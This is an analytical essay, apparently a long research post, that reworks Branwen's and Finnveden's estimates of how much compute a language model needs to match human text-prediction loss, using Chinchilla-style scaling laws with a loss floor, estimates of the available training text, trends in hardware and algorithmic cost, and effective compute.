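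An expert would predict text about their own subject better than an ordinary reader would, but only on the words that depend on the topic. A random sample of the web covers many subjects, so the expert would have no advantage on most pages. A fairer test of the best that people can do would give each page to someone who knows its topic, but nobody seems to have tried this with GPT-3's test text.

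Extra time helps, but Cover and King's subjects, who had the most time, still had losses of at least 1.25 bits. The tools people are allowed to use matter more. Shannon allowed a dictionary and frequency tables, and some of the Ukrainian volunteers reported being able to find the sentences online. A person with unlimited time and a computer could train a language model and copy its probabilities. Human level would then be whatever the best model achieves, so no amount of compute would exceed it.

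A critic of the Redwood post argued that people would easily beat models that had only the data, computation and senses that people have. That may well be true, but the compute multiple depends on the loss people reach with what they have learned, not on how efficiently they learned it.

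## How later scaling laws change the estimate

Even if people did reach a loss of 0.86 nats on web text, Branwen's multiple would still depend on loss following a pure power law. The loss curve has to bend away from a pure power law at some point, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers have since fitted laws that include the bend, and under the best-known law for text, GPT-3 is well into it.

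### Adding a floor

The usual way to include the bend is to add a constant to the power law, as OpenAI did for GPT-4:

L = E + a × C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, and each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the rest, the reducible loss.

Henighan and colleagues fitted this form in 2020 to models of images, video and maths problems. For pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, the loss was 3.13 nats per token (one colour value of one pixel) plus a reducible part that shrank with an exponent of 0.19. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the pictures and the reducible part as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This interpretation holds only if an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. Two estimates of the constant for slightly larger pictures supported it, with 2,023 nats per picture from the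 trend in compute and 2,013 from the trend in the amount of data.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" gives no floor for language, meaning no estimate of the lowest loss a model could reach. Its language fit is the same as the GPT-3 line, and it reports that even the largest language models did not yet give a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. The floor is easy to find for tiny images because large models get within a few nats of it, out of about 600 per image. GPT-3 was apparently not close enough to the floor for text to estimate it.

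The maths results show that any fitted floor can include errors caused by the training data as well as real unpredictability. Each answer follows from its question, so the true entropy is zero. Yet on problems that went beyond the training material, the fits gave floors of 0.28 nats (from model size) and 0.14 nats (from compute).

### Chinchilla

The first widely used floor for text came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. They wanted to know how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, and they worked it out in three ways:

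- They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and noted which one had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses.

Hoffmann and colleagues found in three analyses that the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. With ten times the compute, most of the increase goes to a larger model under Kaplan's rule, while under Hoffmann's the model and the number of training tokens each become about three times as large. Hoffmann's rule works out in practice to about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

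The fitted formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the constant 1.69 should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice on the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their fits gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text, although they warn that some of this text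 may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set.

Dividing compute better between parameters and tokens hardly changes Branwen's estimate. The formula gives a loss of 1.98 for a model with GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter reaches the same loss with about 45% of the compute. That reduction, roughly a factor of two, is very small next to the estimate's factor of 2.2 million. The formula's constant term matters far more, because no amount of compute brings the predicted loss below 1.69.

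### Why Kaplan's advice was different

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much a model's parameters change at each step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run, so runs they evaluated early had not yet benefited from the lower rate, and short training looked worse than it was.

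Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one thing at a time on two sets of web text. The figures are the exponents for how the best model size grows with training compute, which Hoffmann put at about 0.5.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
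|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size. The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each possible token. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understated the compute used to train small models. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best run for some small models. Learning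 rate decay, the cause that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about the division of compute without training any large models. They also explained why the two laws for loss differ, which matters more here. They used a Chinchilla formula with a floor of 1.82 to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes covering Kaplan's range. Then they counted parameters as Kaplan had and fitted a power law with no floor. It fitted well, with an exponent of 0.069, or 0.066 when they generated the curves with a floor of 1.69. Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.057.

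The match is only rough, but data generated with a floor of 1.82 looked like a straight line over Kaplan's range. Kaplan's straight line is therefore weak evidence against a floor.

### The refit

The 1.69 is itself uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit by reading the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the points in one of Hoffmann's charts. They got

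L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The published version fitted the same data clearly worse. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop explains why they reported an oddly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

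The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with Hoffmann's other two methods, whereas the published formula implied about 70 for a model like Chinchilla. The refit also changes the estimated irreducible loss by 0.12 nats, which is about four times the refit's standard error and half the reducible loss that the original formula predicts at GPT-3's compute.

### Rerunning the estimate

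Both formulas can replace the GPT-3 line in Branwen's calculation. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 120 × N². GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP then pays for a model with 51 billion parameters and about 1.0 × 10^12 tokens. The original formula, with its unrounded constants, gives

L = 1.693 + 0.095 + 0.156 = 1.94

At 2.2 million times that compute, both parameters and tokens are about 1,480 times larger, and

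L = 1.693 + 0.008 + 0.019 = 1.72

The table does the same for other multiples.

| Compute multiple | GPT-3 line | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
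| 2,200,000 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.69 | 1.82 | no limit |

On the GPT-3 line, 2.2 million times the compute halves the loss. The same increase lowers the loss by 11% under Hoffmann's formula and 8% under the refit, although it removes 89% and 93% of the reducible part. The loss never reaches 0.86 under either formula. Most of the improvement comes early, since the first thousandfold increase removes about two-thirds of the reducible loss under Hoffmann's formula. These laws therefore predict smaller and smaller reductions in loss from larger training runs, even when nothing has gone wrong with the training.

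A floor on the loss puts the points in Finnveden's plots of score against loss very close together along the loss axis in his range of 100,000 to 1,000,000, since the last factor of ten changes the loss by less than 1% under Hoffmann's formula. Plotting score against the reducible loss (the loss minus the floor) would spread the points out again, but their positions would then depend heavily on the floor, and the two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12 nats.

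### Does the floor apply to GPT-3's text?

The formulas don't show that Branwen's human level is out of reach for any model, because GPT-3 doesn't fit them. Its loss of 1.73 is below the refit's floor of 1.82 and only 0.04 above the original floor. The formula also predicts that 270 times the compute, the step from a GPT-2-sized model to GPT-3, lowers the loss by about 15%, while the line fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions gives 24%. Either GPT-3's text has a lower floor than DeepMind's or the difference in tokenizers lowers GPT-3's loss per token, and probably both are true to some extent.

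Chinchilla's results on the Pile show how much the text matters. Its loss ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on a set of maths problems, with 0.48 on legal opinions and 0.65 on OpenWebText2, a public collection similar to the WebText2 in GPT-3's training mix. At four characters per token, Hoffmann's floor is 0.61 bits per character. That can only be an average over their mix, since the model was already well below it on code and law. (Branwen's human level, 0.31 bits per character, is lower than Chinchilla's loss on any of the 19 parts, including the code.)

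The floor also depends on passage length. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) presents a theory in which the average loss over a passage converges to the entropy of the whole passage divided by its length, so a model that reads longer passages of the same text should have a lower floor.

So a floor of 1.69 or 1.82 doesn't transfer to GPT-3's text. A rough estimate for that text is still possible. The GPT-3 line has a slope of 0.048, and a law with a floor has the same slope at GPT-3 if

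γ × (1.73 − E) / 1.73 = 0.048

Here γ is the exponent for the reducible loss. Pearce and Song calculate 0.155 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.178 for the refit. With those values, the floor E is 1.19 and 1.26 nats respectively. If GPT-3's curve had already begun to flatten, its slope there was below 0.048 and the floor is higher. These estimates are rough because the exponents come from other texts, but 0.86 is below the floor with either one.

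Branwen's target is reachable only if the floor, γ, is below about 0.095, and even a low floor greatly increases the compute needed to reach it. The table changes only the floor and holds GPT-3's loss and slope fixed.

| Floor (nats per token) | Exponent γ that matches GPT-3's slope | Compute multiple for a loss of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 2.1 million |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 5 million |
| 0.4 | 0.062 | 24 million |
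| 0.6 | 0.073 | 480 million |
| 0.8 | 0.089 | 21 trillion |

(The first row differs slightly from 2.2 million because it starts from the rounded loss of 1.73.) Branwen's figure is therefore the lowest that any law of this kind can give for the human level he uses.

If the fitted floor is the entropy of the text, people can't beat it either, so a floor of 1.2 nats on GPT-3's text would rule out a human loss of 0.86 on the same text. The 0.86 can be right only if the floor is a limit of Transformers trained in the usual way, and people know regularities in text that such models would never learn. The maths fits show that a floor of this sort is possible, but there is little reason to expect one that large for ordinary web text, given how badly people did when they guessed the next token.

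The floor matters much less for the estimates of human performance that experiments support. Matching Shannon's lower bound takes 2.4 times GPT-3's compute on the straight line and about 2.5 times with a floor of 1.19. His upper bound and the betting results are so far above these floors that the choice of law makes no practical difference.

### How far the newer laws reach

Chinchilla's formula is not much safer to extrapolate than the line it replaced. A run combining the most parameters and the most tokens in Hoffmann's experiments would have used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is seven orders of magnitude more. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their curve of lowest loss against compute bends even on a log-log chart, since lines through its first, middle and last thirds had different slopes. They left the problem for later work.

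*Skaling* (2026) tests this kind of extrapolation directly by comparing Chinchilla's formula with a newer law that links the effects of parameters and tokens instead of adding them. On one set of training runs, the error of Chinchilla's formula rose from 0.77 for runs within the fitted range to 2.46 for the most distant ones. The newer law was nearly twice as accurate within the range (0.41) but barely better far outside it (2.32). With a different selection of the runs, Chinchilla's formula had a long-range error of 9.82, against 1.57 for the newer law. A law's accuracy on runs that researchers can afford is a poor guide to its accuracy on much larger ones.

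The formulas also describe dense models, which use every parameter in every prediction. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the model can have many more parameters for the same compute. In a 2022 study by Clark and others, the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the study might have understated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens. A better mixture-of-experts design would reduce the compute needed to get close to the floor. It would lower the floor itself only if the floor comes from the network and not from the text.

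### Is there enough text?

The larger problem with the Chinchilla rule is the amount of text it requires. At 20 tokens per parameter, Branwen's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute would train a model with 76 trillion parameters on 1.5 × 10^15 tokens, about eight times as much text as Kaplan's combined law requires for a loss of 0.86.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written. In a version updated in 2024, they multiplied about 250 billion web pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by four bytes per token, to get roughly 5.1 × 10^14 tokens, with a 95% range from 1.3 × 10^14 to 2.1 × 10^15. They judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. But models also gain from training on the same text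 more than once, and they estimated that this is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two corrections nearly cancel, which leaves an effective stock of about 4 × 10^14 tokens.

| Estimate | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of the effective stock |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 100,000 times GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 80% |
| Finnveden, 1,000,000 times | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 times |
| Branwen, 2,200,000 times | 1.5 × 10^15 | 3.8 times |

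There is only enough text to reach the low end of Finnveden's range. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training a model on the whole stock at Chinchilla's ratio would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 150,000 times GPT-3's compute. Their estimate of the stock already includes the gain from training on the same text several times, so a developer can't count on repetition to close the gap. The stock also covers languages other than English.

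Text was still less scarce than it looked in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole Common Crawl archive contains 1.3 × 10^14 tokens. Even the 10% they were confident of using is more than ten times the amount Finnveden worked from.

They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, if training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest sets had about 10^13 tokens in 2024. Developers could run out sooner because they no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio minimizes the training loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites 2028 as the year public text runs out, or 2026 if this practice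 speeds it up.

A developer who runs out of text can still use more compute by training a larger model. They could use Branwen's 7 × 10^29 FLOP to train a model with about 2.9 × 10^14 parameters on the 4 × 10^14 tokens available. Hoffmann's formula gives this model a loss of 1.727, compared with 1.721 if text were unlimited. The difference is small because both losses are close to the lowest the formula allows, but with enough text a model could reach 1.727 with about a quarter of the compute.

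Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, contains about 3.1 × 10^15 tokens of text. Branwen's requirement is half of that, even before low-quality text is removed. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that the web's images and video are equivalent to another 3 × 10^14 and 1.35 × 10^15 tokens respectively. Models could also generate text for later models to train on, but *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* objects that such text is less varied than human writing, which limits its value for training general-purpose models. It seems especially unsuitable here, because the test is how well a model predicts the odd and varied things that people write. Synthetic maths or code might make a model more capable without reducing its loss much on a random web page.

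The shortage of training text matters only at very large multiples of GPT-3's compute. A model that matches Shannon's lower bound, at 2.4 times GPT-3's compute, needs about 1.6 × 10^12 tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, which is close to the 1.4 × 10^12 tokens used to train Chinchilla.

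## What the compute would cost and when it would be affordable

Branwen's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he priced it at roughly $10 trillion in 2020. He wrote that the largest training runs would reach that size in 2027 if they kept growing at the pace OpenAI had measured in 2018. If developers instead waited for the price to fall, it would reach $1 billion in 2038. Finnveden priced a 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold increase at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and thought progress in software and hardware might cut this to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

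### What GPT-3 cost

Both forecasts scale up the cost of training GPT-3, but Branwen's starting figure is almost four times Finnveden's. Branwen used about $5 million, based on an estimate by Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda. The estimate, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, assumes that the run used Nvidia's V100 chip at 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take 355 years to perform 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $4.6 million at the lowest three-year rental price Lambda could find. That is about $1.48 an hour, or 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar.

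In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden assumed 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, at which training GPT-3 would cost $1.3 million. He got this figure by doubling the one in Ajeya Cotra's forecast, because he thought Transformers use a chip's capacity well.

Most of the gap seems to come from the assumed speed of the chip. A V100 can reach 125 trillion operations a second on the low-precision arithmetic used in training. Cotra assumed a training run achieves about a third of a chip's peak. At Lambda's rental price, a third of that peak gives 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to her 1.2 × 10^17. Two-thirds gives 2.0 × 10^17, close to Finnveden's figure. Branwen also pointed out that Li's estimate uses list prices, and large customers may get steep discounts.

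| Compute multiple | FLOP | Price if GPT-3 cost $5 million | Price at 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $5 million | $1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^28 | $500 billion | $130 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^29 | $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2,200,000 | 6.9 × 10^29 | $11 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

Branwen rounded the $11 trillion down to $10 trillion and compared it to what invading Iraq cost the United States. Finnveden thought $1 billion was within a factor of ten of all the money invested in OpenAI by then, and close to what DeepMind spent in a year. Google spent about $30 billion a year on research and development and had about $130 billion in cash, so the low end of Finnveden's price range would have taken nearly all of Google's cash. These prices cover only the final training run. Branwen noted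 that the whole research project costs much more, though a developer can spread that cost over later models.

### The 2027 date

Branwen's earlier date comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. A 2.2-million-fold increase takes 21.1 doublings. Branwen rounded this up to 22 and got 6.3 years, or 2027. Without the rounding, it takes 6.0 years, which is the middle of 2026 if counted from GPT-3's announcement.

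Branwen didn't believe in this date himself. He wrote that most people expected the trend to break soon, and that "this sort of prediction is a good reason why!" Even if chips had become seven times cheaper per operation by 2026, the run would have cost about $1.5 trillion at his starting price. OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. According to OpenAI's analysis, the growth in compute came mainly from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, so cost would eventually limit it. Within weeks of that analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that runs growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

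The trend had already broken when Branwen used it. A chart in his essay shows that GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, only about twice the 1,860 used by AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run should have grown about 500-fold between the two. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend predicted about ten. A longer series, from 2012 to 2022, has a doubling time of 5.7 months, which moves Branwen's date to 2030.

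### The 2038 date

For the later date, Branwen assumed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months. A fall from $10 trillion to $1 billion takes 13.3 halvings, or 17.7 years, which he rounded to 14 halvings and 18 years to get 2038. The arithmetic is fine, but the 16-month figure covers only half of what he meant it to include.

The 16-month figure comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained popular image classifiers and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months.

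Branwen described this 44-fold drop as the fall in cost from hardware and algorithmic progress combined. But it is a drop in the number of operations, which doesn't reflect cheaper hardware, because a calculation takes the same number of FLOP on an old chip as on a new one. Hernandez and Brown separately estimate that hardware became 11 times more efficient over the same period, and say that the two gains multiply. Together they made the same result 484 times cheaper in seven years, halving its cost every nine and a half months.

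In another of their examples, the number of operations needed to train a network to a somewhat higher accuracy on ImageNet fell tenfold. In a public contest for the cheapest training run to that accuracy, the price fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, because entrants also benefited from better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware. A FLOP count is therefore an unreliable guide to price.

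In *Trends in GPU price performance*, the research institute Epoch AI studied 470 chips released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the fastest chips on the market. Combining the 2.07-year doubling time with Branwen's 16 months moves his date from 2038 to late 2030, or to 2032 with the 2.95-year doubling time.

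The 16-month halving time is uncertain. If Hernandez and Brown had stopped training AlexNet after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, when it had already reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, they would have found a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes the method for depending on the exact benchmark and accuracy chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model instead and got a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 25 months.

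Image recognition was also an odd choice for a forecast about text. In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match an early translation system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving every six months. That period was short and included the invention of the Transformer, so progress may have been unusually fast. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models more thoroughly in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the improvement they found is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gives a typical halving time of about 8 months.

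The table shows when a training run that would have cost $10 trillion in early 2020 would cost $1 billion at each of these rates. The last column adds the hardware trend of 2.07 years.

| Compute for a fixed result halves every | Measured on | Algorithms only | Algorithms and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | images, Hernandez and Brown | 2037 | 2030 |
| 9 months | images, later estimate | 2030 | 2027 |
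| 14 months | language, slow end | 2035 | 2030 |
| 8 months | language, typical | 2029 | 2026 |
| 5 months | language, fast end | 2025 | 2024 |

Using Finnveden's price for GPT-3 instead of Branwen's would make every date earlier by two halvings of the cost, or about two and a half years for Branwen's 2038 date. That date was probably about a decade too late, mainly because Branwen used a rate of progress from image recognition and left out hardware improvements.

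All these dates assume that the compute needed for a result no model had achieved will fall as fast as researchers measured it falling for results models had already achieved. Hernandez and Brown think progress is often faster before a new ability first appears. They guess that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If they are right, the dates in the table are too late. The dates would be too early if the best ideas for saving compute run out, and spending $1 billion would not reach the target if the loss has a floor above it.

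### Finnveden's discounts

Finnveden didn't give a year for his forecast. He started with the cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices and divided it by ten for better software, after allowing for shortages of text. He then divided by ten again for the cheaper hardware he expected within five to ten years.

Finnveden's hardware discount was reasonable given the evidence he had. Over the previous 40 to 50 years, the price of computation had fallen tenfold every three to four years, but over the last 12 years it had fallen tenfold only once. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold fall took about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit, and 5 years for the combined 16-bit multiply-and-add that matters most for neural networks. Cotra expected a tenfold fall every eight or nine years. Finnveden thought it could be faster if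 chips became more specialized, though he warned that gains from specialization can't continue forever. Epoch AI later estimated that price-performance doubles every 2.07 years, or increases tenfold in about seven years, which is within his range.

He was more cautious about software progress. He wrote elsewhere in the post that he would be unsurprised if new designs or training methods cut the compute needed by one or two orders of magnitude in five years, but he allowed for only about one because he expected developers to need less efficient sources of data.

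Finnveden also worked out what a larger model would cost to use. In 2020, OpenAI charged one cent for about 250 tokens from GPT-3, or roughly 180 words. If the price rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the models at the two ends of his range would cost about 4 and 16 cents a word. Freelance writers charge 3 to 30 cents a word, and someone paid $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute costs about one cent a word. Finnveden therefore thought the price could seriously limit small, routine uses while the model was worse than people at every task. He expected the price to drop below one cent a word if running a model became at least ten times cheaper. A tenfold drop is enough for the low end of his range but leaves the high end at 1.6 cents.

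Training costs rise faster than running costs as models grow, because a larger model also needs more training text. If chips become ten times cheaper and a developer uses the savings to train with ten times the compute, the model is only about 3.8 times larger, so running it costs a little over a third as much per word as before.

### How fast compute and prices have moved

The largest published estimate of training compute in September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, so compute had doubled about 10.6 times in a little over five years, or about once every six months. The 3.4-month trend would have given about 300,000 times GPT-3's compute by then, almost 200 times the Grok 4 estimate. If the slower pace has continued since, the largest runs in October 2026 use about 9,000 times GPT-3's compute, and a run will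 reach 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in 2030.

Training with 7 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $170 billion in 2030. This estimate starts from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, the figure used in a forecasting model that Epoch AI published that year, and assumes that the number doubles every 2.07 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecast that the most expensive run would not pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, until 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. Developers would have to increase their spending much faster than this forecast to train such a model by 2030.

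The same 2023 model by Epoch AI also puts the ceiling on spending between 0.014% and 1.46% of the world's annual output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. Branwen's $10 trillion is about six times the upper end. The $170 billion price for 2030 is well inside the range, but nobody knows whether a government or company would spend that much on a single model.

How quickly compute has become cheaper since 2020 depends on which starting price was right. Epoch AI's 2023 figure is a 1.7-fold improvement on Finnveden's 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in three years, which is slower than either of the GPU trends, but a nearly sixfold improvement on Lambda's price. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Lambda's is a cloud rental price and Epoch AI spread the cost of a $5,000 chip over its working life.

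OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size that Meta released in 2022, is a closer comparison. It cost roughly a tenth as much to train as GPT-3, mainly because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which rented for about the same as V100s but could do up to six times as much work. A halving every 16 months, the rate Branwen used, would have cut the cost only about threefold in those two years. Most of the extra saving came from better hardware, which his rate left out.

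Finnveden's estimate of around $1 billion for a thousandfold increase looks about right. Grok 4 used somewhat more compute than that, which would cost $1.25 billion at Epoch AI's 2023 rate and perhaps half as much at 2025 prices. Spending on the largest runs probably grew faster after 2023 than it had before. Epoch AI found that investment in large-scale runs grew by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, and it estimated that the most expensive run of 2023 cost $61 million. Two more years of growth at those rates would bring the cost to between about $100 million and $390 million, less than the roughly $600 million that Grok 4's compute would have cost at 2025 prices.

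### Effective compute

Raw compute understates developers' progress because better algorithms now achieve more with each operation. Epoch AI defines effective compute as the physical compute a result would have taken if algorithms had not improved. It equals the physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date, which here is GPT-3's announcement in May 2020, 5.2 years before Grok 4.

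Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months means efficiency rises almost threefold each year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is higher, at about sixfold a year.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over 5.2 years | Effective compute of Grok 4, as a multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 300 | 480,000 |
| 6 times | 11,000 | 18 million |

Branwen's 2.2 million lies between the two, and a gain of four times a year would match it almost exactly. Because the gain compounds, Ho and colleagues' own range of 5 to 14 months gives estimates from 35,000 to 9 million. Effective compute passed 2.2 million in late 2024 at the faster rate, or in early 2026 at the slower one if compute kept growing at the same pace after Grok 4.

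Jumps of this size have happened before. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called the estimate speculative but thought it was, if anything, too low.

Branwen's 2027 date is about right for effective compute, although he calculated it for physical compute. The 3.4-month trend he extrapolated was too fast, but he also left out algorithmic progress, which would have made up for the difference. Even with his 16-month halving time, compute growth since 2020 would bring the effective multiple to 2.2 million in late 2027.

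Including these gains greatly lowers the estimated cost. At the slower rate, matching Branwen's run in mid-2025 took about 7,300 times GPT-3's physical compute, which would cost about $6 billion at Epoch AI's 2023 prices. Branwen's schedule implied that it would still cost around $700 billion then. The cost for Finnveden's range is $260 million to $2.6 billion, lower than his discounted estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion. Most of the difference comes from better algorithms, which reduced the compute needed about 300-fold, while he had allowed for a net saving of tenfold. The largest companies could have afforded such a run by mid-2025, whatever loss it would have achieved.

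These estimates don't mean that a model reached a loss of 0.86 on web text in 2025. An effective multiple of 2.2 million means that training with GPT-3's methods would have needed that much compute to do as well. That much compute gives a loss of 0.86 only if GPT-3's line doesn't flatten before that point. The efficiency gains were also measured on smaller models and may not carry over in full to a much larger one.

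Part of the compute and progress also went into things other than text prediction. Some of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and its parameters change to make successful answers more likely. This can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without helping it predict the next word of a random web page. An efficiency estimate based on benchmark scores includes all of these gains, most of which an estimate based on loss would leave out.

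How well people predict text affects the estimate more than any of these corrections. If people's loss on web text is near Shannon's lower bound, a model needs only about 2.4 times GPT-3's compute to match it. If efficiency tripled each year, the amount of compute used to train GPT-3 would have been enough by early 2021, at a cost of a few million dollars.

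## What human-level text prediction would show about ability

Kokotajlo asked how well people predict text because he hoped the answer would show when language models would match people in general. The compute multiple helps with that only if a model that predicts text as well as a person must also have something like a person's knowledge and reasoning. This is hard to believe, because models much smaller than GPT-3 beat people at the guessing games.

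### Kokotajlo's test

In *Where is human level on text prediction*, Kokotajlo suggested that predicting internet text as well as a person does might be "HLAGI-complete", meaning that only a person or a human-level artificial general intelligence (HLAGI) could do it. This worried him because, if the scaling trend held, GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6 would probably predict text that well and would therefore be a human-level AI.

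The next token after "The bill came to $48, so with a 25% tip she paid $" depends on arithmetic, and the verdict at the end of a court report depends on the evidence. A model that predicted every such token well would have to be able to do sums and weigh evidence.

Branwen restated the argument in terms of pretraining, which means training a model to predict a large body of text before any training for particular tasks:

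1. Language draws heavily on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world.
2. A model can therefore match people's loss only by learning these things about as well as people have.
3. GPT-3 clearly hasn't learned them that well.
4. If GPT-3 matches people's loss anyway, step 2 is false.

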